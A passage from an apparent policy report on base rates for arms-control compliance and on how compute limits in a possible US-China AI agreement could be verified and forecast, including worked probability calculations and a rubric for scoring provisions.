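North Korea's is the only one of the five prominent cases in which a discovery by inspectors led a state to try to leave the treaty, and North Korea was itself the violator. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that inspectors' discoveries rarely cause a treaty's other members to leave.

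### Separate base rates for survival and compliance

A treaty can stay in force even when some of its members violate it. Of the nine NPT members that Kaplow counts as having had weapons programmes, only North Korea had left by 2010. Using exits to measure cheating would have missed the other eight.

Survival also needs a precise definition. New START expired on a date both parties knew in advance, the ABM Treaty ended because one of its two main parties withdrew, and the NPT lost a member but stayed in force. A forecaster should count expiry, collapse and the loss of a single member separately. One party's withdrawal ends a two-country treaty but may hardly affect one with 190 members.

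Suppose an inspected treaty has a 5% chance of ending each year and a 1% chance that a party starts to cheat. An uninspected treaty has the opposite risks, a 1% chance of ending and a 5% chance of cheating. If these risks are independent and a cheat never stops, the chances after ten years are:

| | In force and obeyed | In force but violated | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected treaty | 54% | 6% | 40% |
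| Uninspected treaty | 54% | 36% | 10% |

The uninspected treaty has a higher survival rate than the inspected one but a lower compliance rate, and the two are equally likely to be working. The inspected treaty usually fails by ending, so the parties know they have lost its protection and can prepare, whereas they may rely on the uninspected one for years after it has failed.

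## What could be verified in an agreement on AI computing and training

How far the record of past treaties applies to AI depends partly on how much of a violation outsiders could see. Most proposals concern the training of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that restricts the scale of training. Daley considers a milder agreement, in which the two countries would declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, without limiting their size. Either agreement would need a compute threshold, which is the amount of computation above which training a model would be prohibited or have to be reported.

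### Why training leaves traces

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The amount of computation in a run is

number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

In 2023 the United States set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for AI training runs, but it has since dropped the threshold. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run at the threshold would need about 69 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. Those chips, with cooling and other equipment, would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Newer chips could do the same work in smaller numbers and with less power.

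A large AI training site needs a large building, heavy power lines and a cooling system, all of which satellites can see. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, so monitors could count them as they leave the factory.

This advantage may not last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy, because China was trying to build its own supply chain, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. But the more China makes for itself, the more a count of chips will depend on access to Chinese factories.

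### The proposed checks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) survey most of the ideas. The second survey, whose lead author also wrote the 2023 study of nuclear verification, divides the problem into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that no large-scale computing goes undeclared.

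| Check | What it observes | What it would miss | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many AI chips there are, and where | Smuggled or secretly made chips; who is using them | Only in national export controls |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Undeclared sites; what the chips compute | Could start as soon as governments allow it |
| Records of chip use | Which jobs took up the chips' time | False entries, unless someone can test them | Operators can keep logs; states have no trusted way to test them |
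| Hardware attestation | A chip's location or the software it ran | Chips that lack the feature or that someone has altered | Some chips have early versions, probably not secure against a state |
| Network monitoring | Data passing between chips | Chips without a monitor; well-disguised work | Needs design and testing |
| Power and other sensors | Whether physical activity matches the records | Which model the chips were training | Needs design and testing |
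| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything staff know | Projects with few, loyal staff | Could start now; effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and plans | Whatever a state hides well | In use |

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer can split a training run among several sites. In the simplest version, inspectors count the chips at each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. The first count is the difficult part because companies will have bought many chips before any agreement. If a country had 3 million chips and the first count missed 1% of them, the 30,000 uncounted chips would be enough for the run described above.

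Existing chip controls are a poor foundation for verifying an agreement. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) found that the US agency that enforces export controls was struggling to carry out its existing checks because of a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but IAPS did not expect this to close the gap. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries.

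Future chips could report their own location. A server would send the chip a signal and time the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most about 500 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. The weak point is that anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else.

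### Accounting for what the chips did

Locating the chips would be enough to verify a limit on their number. Verifying a limit on training would also require information about how the owner used them. Under "compute accounting", a data centre keeps a record of its jobs and shows that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run.

A data centre with 50,000 H100s has 438 million chip-hours a year. A training run at the threshold needs 69 million, or 16% of that, so to rule out such a run, the operator would have to account convincingly for at least 84%. But a country with a million such chips has 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, and the same run would take only 0.8% of them, so even a national register that was 99% complete could miss it. Chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, though, so scattered spare hours are much less useful than one large block.

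To test the register, monitors could rerun random pieces of the declared work and check whether the results matched. If false entries covered 16% of the chip-hours, a sample of 20 pieces would have a 97% chance of including at least one. If they covered 0.8%, the chance would be 15%. The monitors would also have to recognise the false entries in their sample, and Baker and colleagues list detecting jobs designed to fool such tests as an unsolved problem. Both countries would have to trust the computers used for the reruns, and Scher and Thiergart think that trust would be hard to establish.

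Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. A link that carries roughly 0.4 megabytes a second would be enough for the group to serve users 100,000 words or word fragments a second. To help train a trillion-parameter model by the usual method, the group might have to send about 2 terabytes after every step, which would take 58 days over the same link. Inspectors could check the link without seeing any code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes. The limit would become less effective if developers learned to train with much less communication.

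### Evidence from the hardware

Some AI chips already have security features that can confirm which software they are running. In principle, a chip could produce a signed record of its activities that its owner could not alter. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually reveal more than any other, but it has unsolved technical problems, and owners might have to replace older chips. It also requires trust in the supplier, and American and Chinese officials would have reason to suspect hidden functions in each other's chips.

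External devices partly avoid this, because experts from both countries could examine them before installation. A network tap copies the data moving between chips so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared job. Power meters and other sensors could show that supposedly idle chips were busy, but not what the chips were computing. Owners could add both kinds of device to chips they already have, though the strongest versions of the tap would need redesigned equipment around the chip.

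Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that the layers are largely independent. Independence would make the layers much more effective together, because three independent checks that each had a 40% chance of catching a violation would have a 78% chance combined. But a secret data centre would have no taps or sensors, and its owner might have disabled the chips' own reporting. Several layers could then fail for the same reason, leaving the chip count and human sources to find the site.

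### Staff and spies

Whistleblowers could expose violations without any new technology. If 200 people knew about a forbidden training run and each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be 63%. With 20 people, it would be 10%. The assumed reporting rate may be far too optimistic for a repressive state. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and more than 14 years passed before a defector revealed its scale. AI systems may also take over more of the research, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

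Intelligence agencies already look for foreign data centres and chip smuggling, which they can do without permission. However, their findings are hard for others to confirm, as the accusations about Iraq showed.

### How much could start now?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, concluded that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. By its estimate, checking rules on AI in data centres would be possible within a few years, given serious effort, but checking rules on AI in weapons and mobile devices would be much harder. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

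These judgements are compatible. Counting, visiting, interviewing and spying could begin quickly, but they resemble the methods that missed secret weapons work in the past. The more capable technical methods are mostly unfinished. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight (such as inspections and interviews), proof (such as cryptographic records) and infrastructure (such as chips and power supplies). It also finds that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Self-reporting is the easiest to start, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that it cannot replace external checks.

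### Objections to monitoring compute

The same chips can serve a chatbot, a drug company and a weapons laboratory. Monitors checking a rule about the size of training runs would not need to know what a model is for, but they would still have to account for the chips in military data centres. Exempting those sites would create an obvious place to hide a run. States have reached the fewest arms control agreements on technologies that are widely used and have both civilian and military purposes.

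Monitoring also leaks secrets. Daley notes that records of chip use could show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do national security work and how a company organises its research. Cryptography can partly address this. A "zero-knowledge" proof can show that a statement is true, such as that a run stayed below a limit, without revealing the data behind it. Dong, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for such methods in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Similarly, amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, wants the parties to define a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while everything else stays hidden. So far, according to Daley, researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, which falls far short of protecting a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. Even a series of yes-or-no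 answers could reveal secrets when combined with satellite images and power data.

Efficiency gains weaken any fixed threshold. If developers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, after three years they need only an eighth as much. A training run that once took 30,000 chips would then take fewer than 4,000 for the same length of time, well below the limit. The parties could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to agree on each change and monitor many more sites and more ordinary research. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a model used less than a certain amount of computation does not prove it is safe.

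Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each problem, which uses more computation but needs no new training run. Compute accounting could in principle include this use. The limits on connections between chips would not help, because they are designed to leave chips free to run finished models. Monitors would need to know where every copy of the model was. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the model's weights, the numbers that define it, inside a closely watched data centre. Governments could also test one another's models, if they could be sure they were testing the model in use.

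### Do these problems make one another worse?

Daley thinks that fear of espionage and demands for proof reinforce each other. A government that fears espionage restricts what monitors can see. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use the resulting doubt about compliance to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and renews the fear of espionage. AI speeds up this cycle because the software that finds violations can also extract secrets from the same data, including data stored years earlier. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

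An AI agreement would also need much faster detection than older treaties usually achieved, for example through devices that report while the chips are running. Daley writes that discovering a model after a developer has trained and copied it provides information but not a warning. The secret weapons programmes in this report had roughly a 10% chance of being discovered each year. At that rate, outsiders would have less than a 3% chance of discovering a three-month training run before it ended.

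Daley wants inspected countries to be able to check what monitors have collected and kept. He also proposes that independent teams test possible ways of cheating and publish how uncertain their results are, so that opponents cannot treat every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. His model is an international group of scientists that spent two decades testing methods later used for the 1996 nuclear test ban, though he says the work for AI cannot take that long.

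Baker reads the nuclear record more hopefully. Governments may not want to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all of them disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. His rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres at or below what governments accepted for nuclear inspections. The strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors covered research reactors before they covered all of a country's declared nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried.

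Baker's precedents all come from signed agreements, so they leave out the hardest cases. His conclusion also depends on someone developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and Daley doubts that anyone has shown this can work against a determined state. The two disagree less than they seem to. Baker is persuasive about the cost of inspections and the location of sites, while Daley's worries apply mainly to what happens inside the chips. Joint trials could settle part of the question of whether chip inspections can work.

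Trials cannot make governments want to cooperate. Daley's bargain works only if both countries expect a lead in AI to be temporary, because a government that expected its lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to warn its rival.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on computing or training. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Both governments published nearly the same text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that the White House used "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on military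 crisis communications. Washington had kept its chip export controls out of its proposal for incident alerts, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anyone can check whether the dialogue meets if the governments announce it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the round would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks were still due, and neither government appears to have announced since that they took place.

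The channel is harder to check. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). If one country did not report an accident, the other would have to discover it independently. Even then, it could not call the failure to report a violation, because neither government has published a duty to report.

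The November commitment is vaguer still. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said the agreement covered any "major military operation". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without human approval would break the first version but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the commitment would work.

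A commitment to human control has precedents. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's account of the September 2026 summit said that AI "must be kept under human control", as Lonergan recounts. Neither statement came with a way to check compliance, and it is hard to imagine a good one. An outside observer can see a missile strike but not who or what approved it. A government could produce a record of an officer's approval, but doing so might reveal how its weapons work, and the record would not show whether the officer had considered the decision or merely pressed a button.

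Lonergan regards the September steps as confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what either can build. These steps could still lead to measures that outsiders can verify. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, has since recommended using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

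## Scoring AI treaty provisions and choosing a base rate for each

Forecasters should score each provision of an agreement separately, because outsiders may be able to check compliance with only some of them. Reporters can confirm whether the United States and China hold their talks on AI, but the planned incident channel will not show whether a country has failed to report an accident. A single probability that the two countries will "comply" would be too low for the talks or too high for the channel.

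The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how much violation rates can differ within one treaty. Eight members had declared stockpiles by 2023, and all eight destroyed what they declared, though several missed deadlines. But Syria and Libya had hidden other weapons, so two of the eight, or 25%, broke the duty to declare everything. Across all 193 members, the proven violation rate is only 1.0%. Even 25% may be too low, because a state that hid its whole arsenal would not be among the eight.

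Provisions also support one another. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report by the US Congressional Research Service, describes a verifiable treaty as an "interlocking web of constraints and provisions" that deter cheating, make it more expensive or help others detect it sooner. A cap on training is easier to check if the parties have also declared their chips, so the cap's score should change if negotiators drop the declarations.

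A forecaster can still combine the estimates for each provision afterwards. If four provisions each have a 2% chance of violation and a fifth has a 40% chance, the chance that a party breaks at least one is 1 − 0.98^4 × 0.6, or about 45%, assuming the risks are independent. A single figure for the agreement would not show that nearly all of this risk comes from the fifth provision.

### The Uppsala score

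The most detailed attempt to quantify verification comes from a two-day research event that Uppsala University held in April 2026. Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables. They gave the most weight, 2.0 each, to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. They gave a weight of 1.5 each to whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or reject them, and to how many phases of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. They gave less weight to the inspectors' independence and to provisions on national technical means.

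| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but there are large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scores low, although germs can be as deadly as many of the weapons covered by higher-scoring treaties. The researchers think the politics of each negotiation explains these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does.

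The score measures what a treaty's text provides, which can differ greatly from what happens in practice. The INF Treaty has a single score covering both its 13 years of inspections and the 18 years after they ended. New START would score 56.8 even for 2024, when neither side was admitting inspectors or sending data. The Antarctic Treaty lets its leading members inspect any station on the continent at any time, yet it scores slightly below the BWC, which has no inspectors.

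The score is also not a detection probability. START I scores about three times as high as the BWC, but the few cases described earlier suggest a much smaller gap in detection, with a yearly probability of about 7% without inspectors and 10% with them. The weights are also judgement calls, and the team built a tool that lets users change them and see how the rankings shift.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks compliance. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level has no oversight, and nearly 40% of the agreements fall there.

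Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification, their top level, in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. They apply that level loosely, since it includes the INF Treaty, whose two parties inspected each other. The decline is still a reason to doubt that a new AI agreement will include strong verification.

Miars and colleagues similarly think that reporting duties and triggers for further checks would transfer fairly easily to the most capable AI models, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to arrange or justify.

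### A rubric for single provisions

The rubric below is this report's own, and nobody has tested it. Each provision can score up to two points on each of five criteria.

| Criterion | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trace | Outsiders can see a violation, or its victims can report it | Outsiders get ambiguous or occasional clues | Outsiders see nothing useful |
| Agreed baseline | The parties share a definition and a starting count or date | They share only one of these | They share neither |
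| Distinguishability | Forbidden activity looks unlike anything permitted | Outsiders can tell them apart with some effort | They look the same |
| Access needed | None | Limited access to declared sites or records | Deep access to secret systems |
| Time to detect against time to benefit | Others would find out well before the violator gains | Both would take about as long | The violator gains first |

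The criteria for distinguishability and access come from Vaynman and Volpe, and the time criterion adapts the American standard for adequate verification.

The SALT I limit on building new missile silos would get all ten points, because satellites could detect silos and the agreement barred both sides from starting new ones after a set date. The BWC's ban on developing biological weapons would get one point, for ambiguous clues such as the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. These scores are weak support for the rubric, since the two cases helped inspire it.

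Here are the scores for six provisions that an AI agreement might contain, each judged on its own.

| Provision | Visible trace | Agreed baseline | Distinguish-ability | Access needed | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Advance notice of training runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Training compute cap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Incident notification | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
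| Ban on a line of research | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human control of weapons decisions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chip declarations score highest because an undeclared chip breaks the rule whatever it is computing, so inspectors don't have to judge its purpose. Hidden chips are also of little use until they have run for months, which gives others some time to find them. Declarations lose points because companies already own many chips that nobody has counted.

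A cap on training scores much lower because a forbidden run looks from the outside like permitted work, and it might be over in three months. Checking for one would require access to records of chip use, including those at military sites. If the agreement also had chip declarations and a reliable way to account for each chip's time, the cap might score five.

The advance notice provision uses the same threshold but requires less. A developer that skips the notice gains little except secrecy, which ends when it releases the model. If it keeps the model for its own use, the omission could stay hidden much longer.

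An incident may have victims abroad, but a country that doesn't report an accident looks the same as one that had none. Violations of a research ban could also be hard to detect. Baker and colleagues limit their survey of verification methods to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and a team could test many new ideas with far fewer. Outsiders might still notice that papers on the subject had stopped appearing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred in 1942 that the United States was working on an atomic bomb partly because American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission.

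Human control gets no points because outsiders cannot see who approved a strike, and because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's descriptions of the November 2026 promise, reported by AsiaOne, leave its scope unclear.

Even a clear definition of human involvement might not ensure much control. Tefera and colleagues describe an American missile strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing 168 people according to Iranian authorities. The researchers cite an investigation that blamed the strike on an AI targeting system with outdated data, and write that the humans involved in effect deferred to the system. A rule that only required human involvement might have permitted this.

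The totals are good enough to rank provisions but not much more. A provision that scores four is not twice as checkable as one that scores two on access and zero on everything else. When a technology's attributes conflict, Vaynman and Volpe judge which ones matter most in that case instead of adding up points. Forecasters should do the same. If a violation leaves no trace, or the parties haven't agreed on what counts as one, high scores on other criteria help very little.

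### The closest historical case for each provision

The rubric shows only how likely a violation is to be discovered. To estimate how likely one is to occur, a forecaster needs a reference class of past cases, ideally ones in which governments had the same kind of obligation.

| Provision | Closest case | What the record offers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations | CWC stockpile declarations | 2 of 8 declaring states hid weapons |
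| Advance notice of training runs | Notice of military exercises under the Vienna Document | Disputed figures near a threshold, but no full count |
| Training compute cap | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Neither party clearly broke the limit, despite accusations |
| Incident notification | 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | A large release in 2017 that no government reported |
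| Ban on a line of research | BWC | 1 of 5 nuclear powers violated it, or 2 of 5 with American findings |
| Human control of weapons decisions | 1994 American and Russian promise not to aim missiles at each other | No known violation, and no way to find one |

The Vienna Document requires a state to invite observers to any exercise with 13,000 or more troops. Russia and Belarus said that their Zapad exercise in September 2017 would involve about 12,700. Western governments estimated several times that number, but Russia could argue that many of the troops belonged to separate exercises. An AI developer could similarly stay below a reporting threshold by describing one large training run as several smaller ones.

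Like a compute cap, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the size of an activity without banning it. However, other countries can detect a nuclear explosion by its seismic waves, and a training run produces no such signal, so the clean compliance record that Baker found is only mildly encouraging for a compute cap.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers concluded that it most probably came from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia's Urals, but Russia denied this and no government reported an accident. The 1986 convention covers only releases that could matter for safety in another country, and the amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone. Russia's silence might therefore have been lawful even if Mayak was the source. The American and Chinese incident channel has the same gap because its alert thresholds,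 EconoTimes reported, remain unclear.

Tefera and colleagues compare autonomous weapons with the BWC, since both use civilian technology and major powers have resisted binding checks on both. That comparison suits a ban on such weapons. A promise about who approves a strike is closer to Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin's January 1994 promise to stop aiming long-range nuclear missiles at each other's countries. The United States and China made a similar promise in 1998. Crews could put the old targets back within minutes and nobody could inspect the missiles' computers, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing from the absence of known violations.

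The reference class also depends on who signs. Tefera and colleagues recommend that willing states negotiate rules on autonomous weapons without waiting for the great powers, as states did with cluster munitions. The cluster munitions talks had a two-year deadline and allowed votes, so no single government could block them. The United States, Russia and China are not among the resulting convention's 111 signatories. If a similar AI treaty had few violations, that would be weak evidence of how the United States and China would behave under a treaty of their own.

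Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons why AI may fit these precedents poorly:

- Chemical weapons inspectors can test whether a banned substance is present, while AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.
- International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
- The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

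All three are reasons to expect a lower detection probability than in the past. The researchers suggest that unusual computing patterns should trigger an inspection automatically. Governments would then not have to accuse one another, which they rarely do when a great power protects the suspect. In an agreement between the United States and China, any suspect would itself be a great power.

### Violation, exposure and survival

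Forecasts of treaty compliance often mix up three questions: whether a party violates the agreement, whether anyone publicly establishes a violation, and whether the agreement ends. Past treaties have produced several combinations of answers.

| Agreement and period | Violated? | Publicly established? | Ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, 1975–79 | Yes | No | No |
| INF Treaty, 2008–12 | Yes | No | No |
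| INF Treaty, 2015–19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1998–2002 | No known violation | No | Yes |

A 2008 forecast that Russia would comply with the INF Treaty for the next five years would have been wrong, even though nobody announced a violation in that time.

### A worked forecast for a training cap

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the computation used in any training run, and each relies mainly on its own intelligence gathering to check the other. The forecast covers the first five years of the agreement.

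No compliance record exists for such a cap, so the chance of a violation has to be estimated from compliance with other limits on the most powerful states. The table counts how many parties were in breach within five years of becoming bound. The first two rows cover the five recognised nuclear powers under the BWC. The other rows also include the two parties to each of the INF, ABM, Threshold Test Ban and New START treaties.

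| Reference class | Violators | Rate per party | Chance that at least one of two parties violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, proved cases only | 1 of 5 | 20% | 36% |
| BWC, with American findings | 2 of 5 | 40% | 64% |
| All five treaties, proved cases only | 1 of 13 | 8% | 15% |
| All five treaties, with American findings | 2 of 13 | 15% | 28% |

The last column assumes the two parties decide independently. A forecaster could defend any of these rows, because a compute cap falls somewhere between the BWC, which had no checks and banned something easy to hide, and several of the other treaties, which limited things satellites could count. The example below uses 25%, a round number near the last row.

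The next step is to estimate the chance that foreign investigators or officials discover the violation in time. At 7% a year, the rate for secret weapons programmes without inspectors, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.93^5, or about 30%.

A government that discovers a violation may also keep it secret. American officials disclosed 8 of the 13 nuclear programmes in Carnegie and Carson's study, or 62%. Some of those disclosures were private messages, so 60% is probably a little high for the rate of public accusation, but it is close enough for an illustration.

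The chance that a violation occurs and someone publicly establishes it within five years is then

0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045, or 4.5%

Under the same assumptions, the chance that a party cheats is 25%, and the chance that it cheats and the public learns of it is less than 5%. If five years pass without a public finding, the chance that a party has cheated falls only from 25% to about 21%.

Even the 4.5% figure holds only if the violation starts on the first day. If it is equally likely to start at any point in the five years, investigators have less time to find it. Their average chance of detecting it falls to about 16%, which lowers the 4.5% to 2.4%.

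False accusations, by contrast, raise the chance of an accusation. If a government has a 2% chance of publicly accusing a party when that party is innocent, this adds 0.75 × 0.02, or 1.5 percentage points. The total chance of an accusation would then be 6%, and a quarter of the accusations would be wrong.

The risk that the agreement ends needs its own base rate. The ABM, INF and New START treaties were in force for a combined total of about 76 years, with two withdrawals, or 2.6% a year and about 12% over five years. That rate already includes the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty over a violation, so a forecaster should not add an extra risk that exposing a violation will lead a party to withdraw. The forecaster should count a scheduled expiry separately, since both parties have agreed to it in advance.

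### How wide the range should be

Two violators among 13 parties is very little evidence. One standard method starts by treating every violation rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the cases. It gives a 90% chance that the true rate per party is between 6% and 39%. The corresponding range for the chance that at least one of two parties violates is 12% to 62%.

The real uncertainty is wider still, because the 13 cases are not independent. They cover only five governments, and the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia each appear five times. The calculation also assumes that these treaties are a good guide to AI agreements.

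Even a clean record leaves the base rate uncertain. The two parties to the INF Treaty spent a combined 26 years under inspection without an established breach. If each party's true violation rate were up to about 11% a year, there would still be at least a 5% chance of such a record. At 11% a year, a party has about a 44% chance of committing at least one violation over five years.

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the other two at 25%, 30% or 60%. The violation range comes from the calculation above, and the other two ranges are judgements.

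| Input | Low value | Chance of a publicly established violation | High value | Chance of a publicly established violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 12% | 2.2% | 62% | 11.2% |
| Detection | 5% | 0.8% | 80% | 12.0% |
| Public attribution | 40% | 3.0% | 90% | 6.8% |

Because the three inputs are multiplied, doubling any of them doubles the answer. Detection matters most here because it has the widest range. The low estimate corresponds to a 1% yearly chance of discovery, which is plausible if a country hides chips well. The high estimate requires a chance of about 28% a year, which probably depends on monitoring devices that nobody has finished building. A forecaster should therefore spend most of their time on how anyone would detect a violation.

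If each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the three inputs are independent, the combined 90% range is roughly 0.6% to 17%. A forecaster could reasonably answer 3% or 5%, but giving 4.5% without a range would greatly overstate what anyone knows.

Detection and violation are probably not independent, because better monitoring also deters cheating. If detection rose from 30% to 80% and the chance of violation fell from 25% to 10%, the chance of a publicly established violation would be 4.8%, almost the same as before.

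### Wording a question so that silence does not count as compliance

"Will China comply with the training cap until 2032?" is a bad forecasting question. If nobody hears of a violation, whoever judges the answer will probably mark it "yes", even if nobody was able to look. A better version asks about an event that readers of the news could confirm:

*Between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2032, will the US government, the Chinese government or an inspectorate created by the agreement publicly name a party that trained a model above the cap?*

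A "no" here means only that none of them named anyone. To judge how strongly that suggests compliance, the forecaster needs a second question about the checking itself, such as whether the inspectorate reported each year that it had accounted for at least 90% of the declared chips' time. The result to record depends on both answers.

| | Inspectorate reported enough checking | It did not |
|---|---|---|
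| A party was named | Violation reported | Violation reported |
| No party was named | None found | Unknown |

Neither of the lower boxes should be labeled "complied". Any compliance rate should exclude the "unknown" cases, or at least list them separately.

Forecasters should score a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation and leave open whether the country exceeded the cap. Otherwise, a country that shut out inspectors would be scored either as compliant or as guilty of a violation nobody had shown. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation, and that other parties could presume it hides something worse.

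Small differences in wording can decide the answer to a question. After the September 2026 summit, the White House said the next AI talks would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Talks in October would have satisfied the first wording but not the second. A question could instead ask whether either government will announce by a fixed date that the talks took place.

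The word "agreement" can also be ambiguous. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the same summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, while Wu reported that the two sides had agreed to set up the incident channel. Both descriptions are reasonable, so a question about whether the countries would "reach an AI agreement" could have two defensible answers. The question should specify whether a joint announcement counts or only a signed text.

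A question also needs a backup source. If it depended only on the State Department's yearly compliance report, a missing edition could be mistaken for a finding of no violations.

Five years is too soon to settle the violation question, since about half of all violations could still be secret after ten years. Forecasters can score it provisionally at the deadline and reopen it when archives, defectors or a new government supply better evidence.
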